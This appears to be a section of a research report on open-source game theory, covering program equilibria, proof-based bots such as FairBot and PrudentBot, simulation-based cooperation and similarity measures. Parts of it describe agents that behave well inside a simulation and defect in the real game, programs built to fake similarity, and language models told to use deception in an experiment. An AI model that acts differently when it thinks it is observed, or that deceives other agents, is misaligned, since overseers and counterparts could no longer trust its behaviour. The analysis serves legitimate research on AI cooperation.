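Two programs that can read each other's source code can each check how the other will respond to it, so they don't have to estimate how similar their reasoning is. The link between their choices is then causal, because changing one program changes what the other reads.

Game theorists study this situation as a program game, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, and the actions determine the payoffs in an ordinary game such as the prisoner's dilemma. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing only its own. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that any Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game in which nobody randomises is still an equilibrium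 in the program game, so two programs that always defect remain stable. Reading code can also add better equilibria.

### Cooperating only with exact copies

The simplest program that recognises opponents by their source code cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. CliqueBot gets its own text for the comparison by quining, a technique that lets a program reproduce its own source code.

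With the payoffs from the first section, two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the underlying game. Even a causal reasoner will submit CliqueBot if it knows the other player has, because submitting anything else would cause the other program to defect.

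The idea has appeared several times. Barasz and colleagues trace it to R. Preston McAfee's *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions* (1984) and J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), each of which described a program that cooperates with itself and never with a defector. Ken Binmore also considered players who exchange encodings of their programs before a game, but thought cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma was irrational. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) credits the first formal treatment to Ariel Rubinstein's book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) and Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Tennenholtz defined and named the equilibrium concept.

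He also proved a folk theorem, the game theorists' term for a result that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. A pair of expected payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if the players could produce it by their actions, randomised or not, and each player gets at least what it could secure when the other tries to hold its payoff down. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. So there is an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other defects a third of the time. The first expects 2/3 × 2 = 1.33, and the second expects 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3 = 2.33. Both submit the same text, which specifies each player's actions if the two texts match and defection if they don't. The player with the worse deal can't gain by submitting a different program, because it would then get at most 1.

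Changing a single character prevents this kind of recognition. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) imagines adding a comment to one copy of such a program. The comment doesn't change how the program runs, but the two copies now defect against each other, as would a C++ version and a Python version. Barasz and colleagues expect a population of CliqueBots to split into cliques that defect against one another. A programmer could give the program a list of other texts to accept, but then the programmer is doing the recognising, and the program still can't recognise an opponent that nobody foresaw.

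### Looking for a proof

A better program would work out what its opponent will do. Running the opponent's code can lead to the endless regress described in the first section, so a program called FairBot looks for a proof instead. It cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs because any program can be encoded as a number. If these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

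Two FairBots cooperate with each other if their proof searches can run long enough, but this is hard to predict. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent. This circularity can suggest that both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch put a version of the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first.

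In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof". Löb's theorem states:

if the axioms prove □P → P, then they prove P.

Löb's theorem implies that the axioms can prove □P → P only when they can already prove P. This is surprising because □P → P means only that a proof of P would be correct, and one might expect a good set of axioms to prove that for every statement P. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the axioms could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", they could also prove the Riemann hypothesis.

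Vladimir Slepnev first used the theorem to show that FairBot cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues also give a proof that treats the two FairBots as different programs. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if A has a proof, so □A → B. The first cooperates if B has a proof, so □B → A. The axioms can prove both facts from the programs' code.
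2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) gives both □A and □B.
3. Combining these steps, the axioms prove □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".

Both FairBots find the proofs they are looking for and cooperate. The argument doesn't require their source code to match, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, as long as the axioms they share are enough for the argument. There is no similar proof of mutual defection, because a FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof of defection.

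*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains how Löb's theorem lets the programs cooperate without an endless chain of proofs about proofs. The theorem's proof uses a sentence Ψ, defined as "if this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Suppose Ψ has a proof. The axioms can verify that proof, so they can also prove that Ψ has one. Combined with Ψ, this proves that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is what Ψ states, so we have proved Ψ, and both programs therefore cooperate.

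Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows that they cooperate and that neither player gains by deviating. A player who replaces its FairBot with another program still gets 2 if that program provably cooperates, and at most 1 otherwise.

### Testing whether cooperation is conditional

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot but aren't agents we could make a deal with.

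They give the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate into something that puts the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, but nobody thinks the person should cooperate in return by going out and infecting friends. Rewarding the virus would be a mistake because, like a thermostat, it can't make a deal.

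PrudentBot is their improved program. It cooperates if two conditions hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

The second condition checks that the opponent's cooperation depends on whom it is facing. It needs a stronger system to verify this for FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because it can't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself. The stronger system adds this assumption as an axiom.

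The table gives the payoff of the program on the left against each opponent:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Against these opponents, PrudentBot never does worse than FairBot. It checks how the opponent treats a third party, and Barasz and colleagues prove that it needs this check to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. If a proof-based program considers only how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. This is because FairBot provably cooperates in return, so the program can't distinguish it from CooperateBot.

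No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every possible opponent, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They think opponents like this are unlikely to arise naturally, but they have no formal definition of "best" that excludes them.

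### When the search has to stop

FairBot and PrudentBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. In a 2016 paper, Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. The limit can change the result even against trivial opponents. Ten characters aren't enough to prove that DefectBot defects, but Critch and colleagues think a billion would be plenty.

The ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't cover limited searches, because the proof it promises might be too long to find. Critch proved a version that does. Let P(k) be a statement about programs with limit k, and write □ₙ for "has a proof of at most n characters". Suppose the axioms prove, for every k,

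□f(k) P(k) → P(k),

where f is a function that grows fast enough. Then the axioms also prove P(k) for every k above some threshold. Under the assumptions of the 2022 paper, f can grow as slowly as a multiple of the logarithm of k. For two FairBots with the same code, f(k) is simply k, so they cooperate once their limit is large enough.

Critch's result also covers programs other than FairBot. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates. The limit on proof length may be higher for longer opponents. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other if their limits are large enough. But if an opponent's code is too tangled for FairBot to prove within its limit that the opponent cooperates, FairBot defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated.

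The search is also slow, because going through every possible text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that programs could start with the proof they are likely to need, which would let two FairBots finish in a fraction of a second. This seems a good solution for opponents the programmer has anticipated, but it helps less with an unfamiliar program.

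Critch and colleagues call the limited version of FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also study its reverse, CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD seems nicer than DUPOC, because it cooperates when it finds no proof either way and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. One would expect two CUPODs to find no proof of defection and cooperate.

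Two copies of CUPOD both defect if their limit on proof length is large enough. Let P be the statement that CUPOD defects against itself. If P has a short enough proof, CUPOD finds it and defects, which makes P true. The axioms therefore prove that a short proof of P would make P true, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem they prove P. Both programs find this proof, defect, and get 1 each, while two copies of the more suspicious DUPOC cooperate and get 2 each. In talks to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% predicted that DUPOC would defect against itself.

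Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate because neither understands the other well enough to be sure that it will defect. If they then let each other see how they make decisions, each could defect because it expects the other to. Critch and colleagues recommend that institutions adopt policies more like DUPOC's before they become transparent. The analogy is loose, since organisations don't search for formal proofs, but it suggests that letting others read one's decision procedure isn't always safe.

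In 2022 it was an open problem what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, but they could not rely on the symmetry between the programs, because the proof checker might treat the two actions differently. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates. Swapping the actions turns this into a proof that DUPOC defects, which is what CUPOD looks for, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible if the proof system is sound. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects by default and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates by default and gets 0.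 CUPOD can't prove in time that DUPOC will defect, even though it has DUPOC's complete source code.

Programs that reason about "if I cooperate" can also act on spurious counterfactuals like those in the previous section. Critch and colleagues considered a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and claimed that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues report that Löb's theorem refutes this. CooperateBot never defects, so the statement is true only if the program doesn't cooperate. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, which would make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof and the program defects. Defecting against CooperateBot gives the program a higher payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, but the same reasoning could make it turn down a good deal in another game.

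### Many stable divisions

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an obvious target for two programs, but there is no equally obvious way to divide the 10 units of electricity from the first section. If the agent and its rival don't agree, the agent gets 2 and the rival gets 0. Suppose each side submits a program that outputs a division, and the deal goes through only if both programs output the same one.

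Any division that gives the agent at least 2 units can be a program equilibrium, by the argument behind CliqueBot. Both players submit the same program, which proposes the division if the other program's text matches its own and otherwise refuses every deal. A player who submits anything else gets only its disagreement payoff. There are nine such divisions in whole units, from 2 for the agent and 8 for the rival up to 10 for the agent and nothing for the rival. The Nash bargaining solution, 6 for the agent and 4 for the rival, is one of them, but reading source code gives the players no reason to choose it over the others.

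Replacing the text comparison with proofs doesn't help with this. Suppose the agent's program accepts a division of 7 and 3 if it can prove that the rival's program accepts it too. If the rival's program has the same rule for the same division, Löb's theorem ensures that they agree. But if the rival's program has that rule only for an equal split, neither program finds the proof it needs. They end up with 2 and 0 and lose a surplus of 8 units, although each has the other's complete code.

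Making the programs more flexible may not fix this. Suppose both would accept a split that gives the agent 7, 6 or 5 units. The agent's program looks for a proof that the rival's program accepts 7, then 6, then 5, and agrees to the first split for which it finds a proof. The rival's program does the same in the opposite order. They then fail to agree on any split, at least if both use Peano arithmetic and have no limit on their searches. If both had started with 7, they would have agreed on 7.

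The rival's program would accept the division that gives the agent 7 only after failing to find proofs that the agent's program accepts 5 or 6. Proving that those searches fail requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. So the circular argument that worked for FairBot fails here. It also fails for the equal split, where the roles are reversed, and for 6, where both programs have this problem. Using a stronger proof system for some of the searches could change the result, as it does for PrudentBot, but the players would have to agree on which searches use it, and that choice could favour one of them.

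In 2014, Barasz and colleagues similarly concluded that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem but give no insight into how to solve it. They expect three-player games to be harder still, such as one in which the players divide a prize by majority vote and lose it if no majority forms.

The code shows which divisions the rival's program accepts, but it might not show what the rival's owner wants. An owner who would prefer 3 units to nothing may submit a program that refuses anything below 5, because a program that accepted 3 would probably be offered 3. A list of acceptable deals doesn't include the utility function that the Nash bargaining solution requires.

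### What happens when people and language models write the programs

Most of these theorems concern short programs designed to be easy to reason about, whereas tournament entrants can write whatever they like. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. The top three entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Glass attributes this to how badly attempts to analyse the code went. One tournament is not much evidence, but the result is unsurprising, since no general method can predict what every program will do.

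Language models may be better at this, because they can judge code without a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with 239 programs from a library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked models to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names. It was still right 84.2% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it can't have relied mainly on labels. Models were less accurate on programs that use randomness.

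These are good results for models now well behind the frontier, but the task was fairly easy because the models had to predict a program's behaviour towards one very simple opponent. A bargainer needs to know how the program will treat the bargainer itself, which is harder when the program is also reading the bargainer's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. One game was the prisoner's dilemma repeated for ten rounds. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins, and taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points. Each match lasted ten meta-rounds, and they ran the experiment ten times. Before each meta-round, each player saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program. Each program also received the opponent's current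 code as input when it ran. The researchers told some players simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it would help.

The programs made most use of their opponents' code in the first meta-round, and much less after that. The players still read each other's code between games, and a second language model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of the programs from later meta-rounds as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The programs themselves mostly responded to the opponent's moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and often resembled tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

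The experiment is therefore better evidence that language models can adapt to code they have read than that their programs can recognise a cooperator before the first move. The players could also establish trust through repeated play, whereas two strangers making a single deal would have to rely on the code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of the cooperative type was stable, but so was a population of the deceptive type. They call these results approximate program equilibria. This is a weaker claim than program equilibrium because they compared only three types of player and didn't check whether some other program would do better.

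In Glass's own experiment, published in August 2026, each player submits a short strategy in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, either keeps an endowment of 60 or splits it equally with the other, and the dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the other player's strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Each of nine strategies played as dictator against all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

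A player who receives an amount v has utility ln(1 + v), so keeping everything is worth 4.11 and getting half is worth 3.43. Sharing costs the dictator 0.68 and gives the other player 3.43, about five times as much. These are the total scores of five of the strategies:

| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who also share with defectors | 59.01 |
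| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never share | 40.43 |

Recognition seems to have worked well. Every strategy except Generous withheld its share from Selfish, and Selfish came last. Two other language models repeated the 81 decisions and agreed with the original on 79 and 78 of them. The result also held for other utility functions, as long as half the endowment was worth more than half the value of the whole.

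But when Mirror meets itself, "share if the other would share with me" is consistent with both players sharing and with both refusing. Löb's theorem determines which outcome FairBot reaches with a copy of itself, whereas here the language model chose sharing. Glass defends this choice as what the strategy's author most likely meant. A different interpreter might choose otherwise, and two real bargainers may not have a common interpreter. The strategies were also short and sincere, so the experiment provides little evidence about texts written to mislead the reader.

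The most interesting failure was between two strategies that both reward cooperation. Cooperation coalition withholds its share from Generous because Generous helps defectors. Chivalry punishes any strategy that would do that to Generous, so it withholds its share from Cooperation coalition, which in turn withholds its share from Chivalry. The language model applied both rules as written, but each strategy gets only 4.11 from its two rounds with the other, when it could have had 6.87 if both had shared.

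## Recognition by simulation and by measured similarity

An agent that has its rival's source code may still be unable to prove anything about it, especially if the rival is a large neural network. The agent could instead run the code and observe its output. If it doesn't have the code, it may know only roughly how similar the rival is to itself. Either kind of evidence can support cooperation, but a rival can sometimes cooperate in the simulation, or look similar, and then defect.

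### Running the opponent's code

The simplest simulating program runs its opponent and copies the result. Conitzer and Oesterheld note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) that two of these programs run each other forever, because each needs the other's result before it can return its own.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program called grounded FairBot, which sometimes does decide for itself:

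1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's action.

Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.05. Each run in the chain has a 5% chance of being the last, so a chain averages 1/0.05 = 20 runs, and fewer than one chain in a hundred goes beyond 100 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that simulated it does the same, and so on up to the real player. Both players therefore cooperate every time, although each has only a 5% chance of cooperating without running a simulation first.

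A program that always defects gets 3 when grounded FairBot cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, so with the payoffs from the first section it expects

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

This is less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation as long as ε is below one half. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. If the opponent defects with probability q, it gains q from its own defections, and grounded FairBot copies enough of them to cost it 2q(1 − ε). Its expected payoff is 2 − q(1 − 2ε), which is highest when q is zero. A larger ε makes the chain shorter but defection less costly:

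| ε | Average length of the chain | Payoff to a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 runs | 1.02 |
| 0.05 | 20 runs | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 4 runs | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 2 runs | 2.00 |

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, lists long run times among Grounded FairBot's weaknesses. In this game the agent could shorten them with a larger ε, but it would lose more to defectors. Grounded FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, the fault PrudentBot corrects in FairBot.

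Oesterheld compares grounded FairBot to tit for tat, with nested simulations in place of rounds. He also shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game. Copying works in the prisoner's dilemma only because copying a defection punishes it. If the agent copied its rival's proposal for dividing the electricity, it would accept whatever the rival asked for, so a bargainer would need one of the other strategies.

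To use grounded FairBot, an agent must be able to run a copy of the rival's program on the same kind of input the program will receive in the real game. The agent doesn't need to understand the code. But the rival must be unable to tell a simulation from the real game, because otherwise it could cooperate in simulations, defect in the real game and get a payoff of 3.

### More players and shared randomness

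Suppose a third program joins the game, and each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. If ε is 0.05, each run starts 1.9 further runs on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the probability of the simulations ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%.

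In some games, programs can sustain cooperation by each simulating just one other player, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everybody's payoff and each defector adds 2 to only its own. If every program copies a randomly chosen opponent, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium as long as ε is at most one third. If one player defects, the other two defect often enough to make that defection unprofitable, without needing to know who defected first.

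Random choice fails when a particular player has to be punished. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 units or take 8 for themselves, so defecting gains a player 5. Player 1 can only move 3 units from one of them to the other. If player 2 defects, player 3 can defect in response, and player 2 loses 3. That isn't enough to deter player 2, so player 1 also has to take 3 from player 2. But if player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may only have been punishing player 3. Player 1 might then take 3 units from player 2 and give them to player 3, who defected first.

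Cooper and colleagues solve this with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Say ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.41, 0.77, 0.03. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε, here two. It then simulates every program, including itself, on the sequence starting at 0.03, and again on the sequence starting at 0.77. In the first simulation the count is zero, so the programs act at once. In the second the count is one, so they first simulate what every program did on the sequence starting at 0.03. The real programs therefore have a history of two rounds, in order, and can tell who defected first.

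The simulations always end because each one uses a shorter sequence than the program that started it. They can still be slow, since every level multiplies the number of runs, and the expected running time is infinite when ε is small. But most of the runs are duplicates, so programs that store their results finish in a reasonable time.

With shared randomness, a folk theorem nearly as broad as Tennenholtz's holds for these programs. They can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

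Without shared randomness, the range is narrower. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects takes 14, but only the first two defectors in a fixed order succeed, and everyone else gets nothing. Any two pirates can prevent this by each hiring a lawyer, which leaves all three with 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two can detect this by simulation, but each can punish at most 3/4 of the time, and they can't coordinate when they do it. Both therefore hire lawyers together in at most 9/16 of games. The first pirate averages 10.75 against this punishment and about 10.66 if the others punish by defecting, so it does better by defecting in both cases. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild halting condition, full cooperation isn't an equilibrium here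 for any programs that use each other's code only by running it.

The problem disappears when each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The prisoner's dilemma in this report meets this condition, because cooperating gives the other player 2 and defecting gives the defector 1. Dividing electricity doesn't meet it, because a proposal is worth something only if the other side accepts it.

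Simulating an opponent more than once can also help. In one trust game, a player can keep 3 dollars or send them to a second player, in which case they double to 6. The second player can keep all 6 or return 4. If the first player's program simulates the second's once and sends the money when the simulation returns 4, the second player can profit by keeping all 6 a quarter of the time. It then receives the money in 3/4 of games and keeps an average of 3 dollars when it does, which averages 2.25 dollars per game, compared with 2 from always returning 4. If the first player requires two independent simulations to return 4, the same policy earns about 1.69. This works without shared randomness because the second player's program doesn't simulate anyone, so there is no regress.

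An agent with several rivals therefore needs a runnable copy of each and must be able to choose the random numbers that the copies receive. The full range of outcomes also requires a source of randomness that all the real programs observe.

### When simulators meet provers

One programmer who wants cooperation might write FairBot, and another might write grounded FairBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that these two programs cooperate with each other.

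Let P be the statement that grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. Grounded FairBot then cooperates too, since it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. So if P has a proof, P is true, and this implication is itself provable from the axioms and the two programs' code. Löb's theorem then implies that P has a proof, so FairBot finds it and both programs cooperate.

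The argument is even shorter for a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This statement is true of Grounded FairBot because it copies its opponent's move, so the proof doesn't need Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with grounded FairBot. The original version requires a proof that its opponent defects against a constant defector, but grounded FairBot cooperates with a constant defector 5% of the time. The original would therefore defect, and the two programs would get 1.10 and 0.95 instead of 2 each. Oesterheld's version requires only that the opponent defect against a constant defector with probability at least θ. It cooperates with grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.95 here, so a designer who set θ at 0.99 as a precaution would prevent cooperation.

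With that change, any two of these four programs form a cooperative equilibrium if proof searches are unlimited and ε is at most one half in this report's game. CliqueBot still defects against all of them. The equilibrium result is encouraging for agents whose designers never met, but all four programs were written for the prisoner's dilemma, where everybody knows which outcome to aim for. The provers also have to read the opponent's code and reason about it, whereas grounded FairBot only has to run it.

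### Watching the same simulation

Each grounded FairBot runs its own simulation. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) instead consider a device that takes both agents' code, simulates their meeting and shows them both the result before they act.

A single simulation of this kind doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. If the simulated agents have no screen of their own, an agent that sees a screen knows it isn't being simulated. Its action can no longer affect what the other agent does, so it defects. The simulated agents can foresee this, so their behaviour can't secure cooperation either.

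Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents a screen too, the agents simulated on that screen get one as well, and so on. To stop the chain from going on forever, each attempt to start a simulation has a fixed chance p of failing, say 1%. When an attempt fails, the agents at that level act without seeing anything. Each pair above them sees everything that happened below, and only the real pair's actions affect the payoffs.

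An agent that sees seven nested simulations can't tell whether it belongs to the real pair or to a simulation that someone else is watching. It gains from defecting only if it is real. If it is simulated, whoever is watching sees it defect.

This is strategically the same as playing the game repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round. Let u₁ be an agent's payoff from the actions of the deepest pair, u₂ its payoff from those of the next pair up, and so on. The real pair is in position t with probability p(1 − p)^(t−1), so the agent's expected payoff is

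p·u₁ + p(1 − p)·u₂ + p(1 − p)²·u₃ + …

An infinitely repeated game has the same formula, apart from the constant p, if players value each round at 1 − p times the one before. Strategies and equilibria from repeated games therefore carry over.

One of these is grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. An agent that defects against grim trigger gets 3 if the agent is real and 1 if it is simulated, because every later pair will defect. With p at 0.01, defecting averages 3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99 = 1.02, while cooperating gets 2. In this game, grim trigger and grounded FairBot both need the chance of stopping to be at most one half.

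The folk theorem for repeated games also carries over, including its unfair equilibria. In Kovarik and colleagues' example, one agent demands the right to defect against a cooperator whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10. The exploited agent then expects a payoff of about 1.8, and the other about 2.1. The exploited agent accepts because it would get close to 1 if it refused and was punished by grim trigger.

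The equivalence requires that the device reproduce both agents faithfully, that the agents be unable to distinguish a simulation from reality, and that they care only about what happens in the real game. Some agents in earlier sections would not meet the last condition. An infra-Bayesian physicalist may count a simulated success as a real one, so it could have a reason to defect inside the simulation.

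The chance of failure can differ between levels, but varying it changes each round's weight. A fixed limit on the number of simulations is a more serious problem because it leads every agent to defect. Suppose the device can run at most 50 simulations. An agent that sees 50 knows it is real and defects. An agent that sees 49 therefore knows its action can't influence the level above, so it defects too, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the first round.

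The agents don't have to read each other's code, because the device runs the simulations. But they must see the complete record of nested simulations and have good reason to trust it. A party that controlled the screen could show its rival a long history of cooperation and then defect.

### Seeing only a measure of similarity

An agent often can't simulate its rival. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, ask how much cooperation is possible if two agents each see a single number measuring how different they are. A mediator might provide the number, or the agents might learn that their policies came from the same code base.

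In the main example, each player submits a threshold θ. Its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ, and defects otherwise. The observed difference is

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z,

where Z is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the true difference is 1/4. The first agent cooperates when its noise is at most 1/4, and the second when its noise is at most 1/2, so they cooperate with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2.

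If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more. Its agent now defects at a smaller observed difference, and the difference has also grown by 0.1, so it defects 20% of the time. The other agent's threshold is still 1, but it also observes the larger difference, so it defects 10% of the time. With the payoffs used in this report, the player gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 from the other's, so it breaks even. This is the one-half threshold from the discussion of partial dependence, since the other agent's cooperation changes by half as much as the first's. If the other's cooperation were worth 3 instead of 2, the player would lose 0.1 overall.

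Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is any pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.3, both agents cooperate 30% of the time and each expects a payoff of 1.3. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium.

The shape of the noise also matters. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that, with this report's payoffs, if the noise has a single peak and no upper or lower limit, the agents must choose the same threshold, which can't be above the peak. If the noise is normally distributed, each agent can therefore cooperate at most half the time, for an expected payoff of 1.5.

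More generally, any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The measure can be as crude as 0 for "the expected pair of policies" and 1 for anything else. This gives the same range of outcomes as reading source code, and the players could have the same difficulty choosing among them.

But most of these outcomes need a contrived measure. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also prove a result for symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to every player's payoff. If the measure has a few natural properties, such as that no policy counts as more similar to an agent's than a copy does, then the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff. Similarity can therefore narrow the outcomes to one where access to source code leaves many. The result doesn't cover the division of electricity,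 because the agent has a generator while the rival has nothing, and a proposal's value depends on the reply. It is also less clear what "similar" should mean when the two parties have different roles.

### Learning to cooperate with similar agents

Similarity scores have a practical advantage for machine learning because a single number is easy to learn from. A neural network that read its opponent's complete weights would need an input at least as large as the opponent, whereas most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

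Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of policies on games with more complicated actions than a choice between cooperating and defecting. They trained each policy in turn to earn more against the other's current version. Pairs that started from random settings generally ended up defecting against each other. In a second set of experiments, they first trained each policy to cooperate with copies of itself and to defect against randomly generated opponents. They then trained the policies against each other in the same way as before, and these pairs reached partially cooperative equilibria.

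The experiments show that selfish training doesn't necessarily destroy cooperation between similar agents. They are weaker evidence that cooperation would arise by itself, because the researchers instilled it in the first stage of training. An agent that meets an unfamiliar rival would benefit from knowing whether the rival's training included a stage like that, but the similarity score might not show it.

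### Faking similarity

Deception is impossible in the threshold example because the players submit only a threshold, which determines both the score and the behaviour. Suppose a player could also submit a program that registers as having a threshold of 1 but always defects. The other agent would see a small difference and cooperate, and the deceptive player would get 3.

Duclaux and colleagues turn this weakness into a general result. In their model of partial transparency, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns probabilities to the programs the opponent might be. A transparency map determines which belief each possible opponent produces. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit and any belief that program might receive, it can switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action the player likes. If both players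 have undetectable deviations and neither randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game without transparency, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

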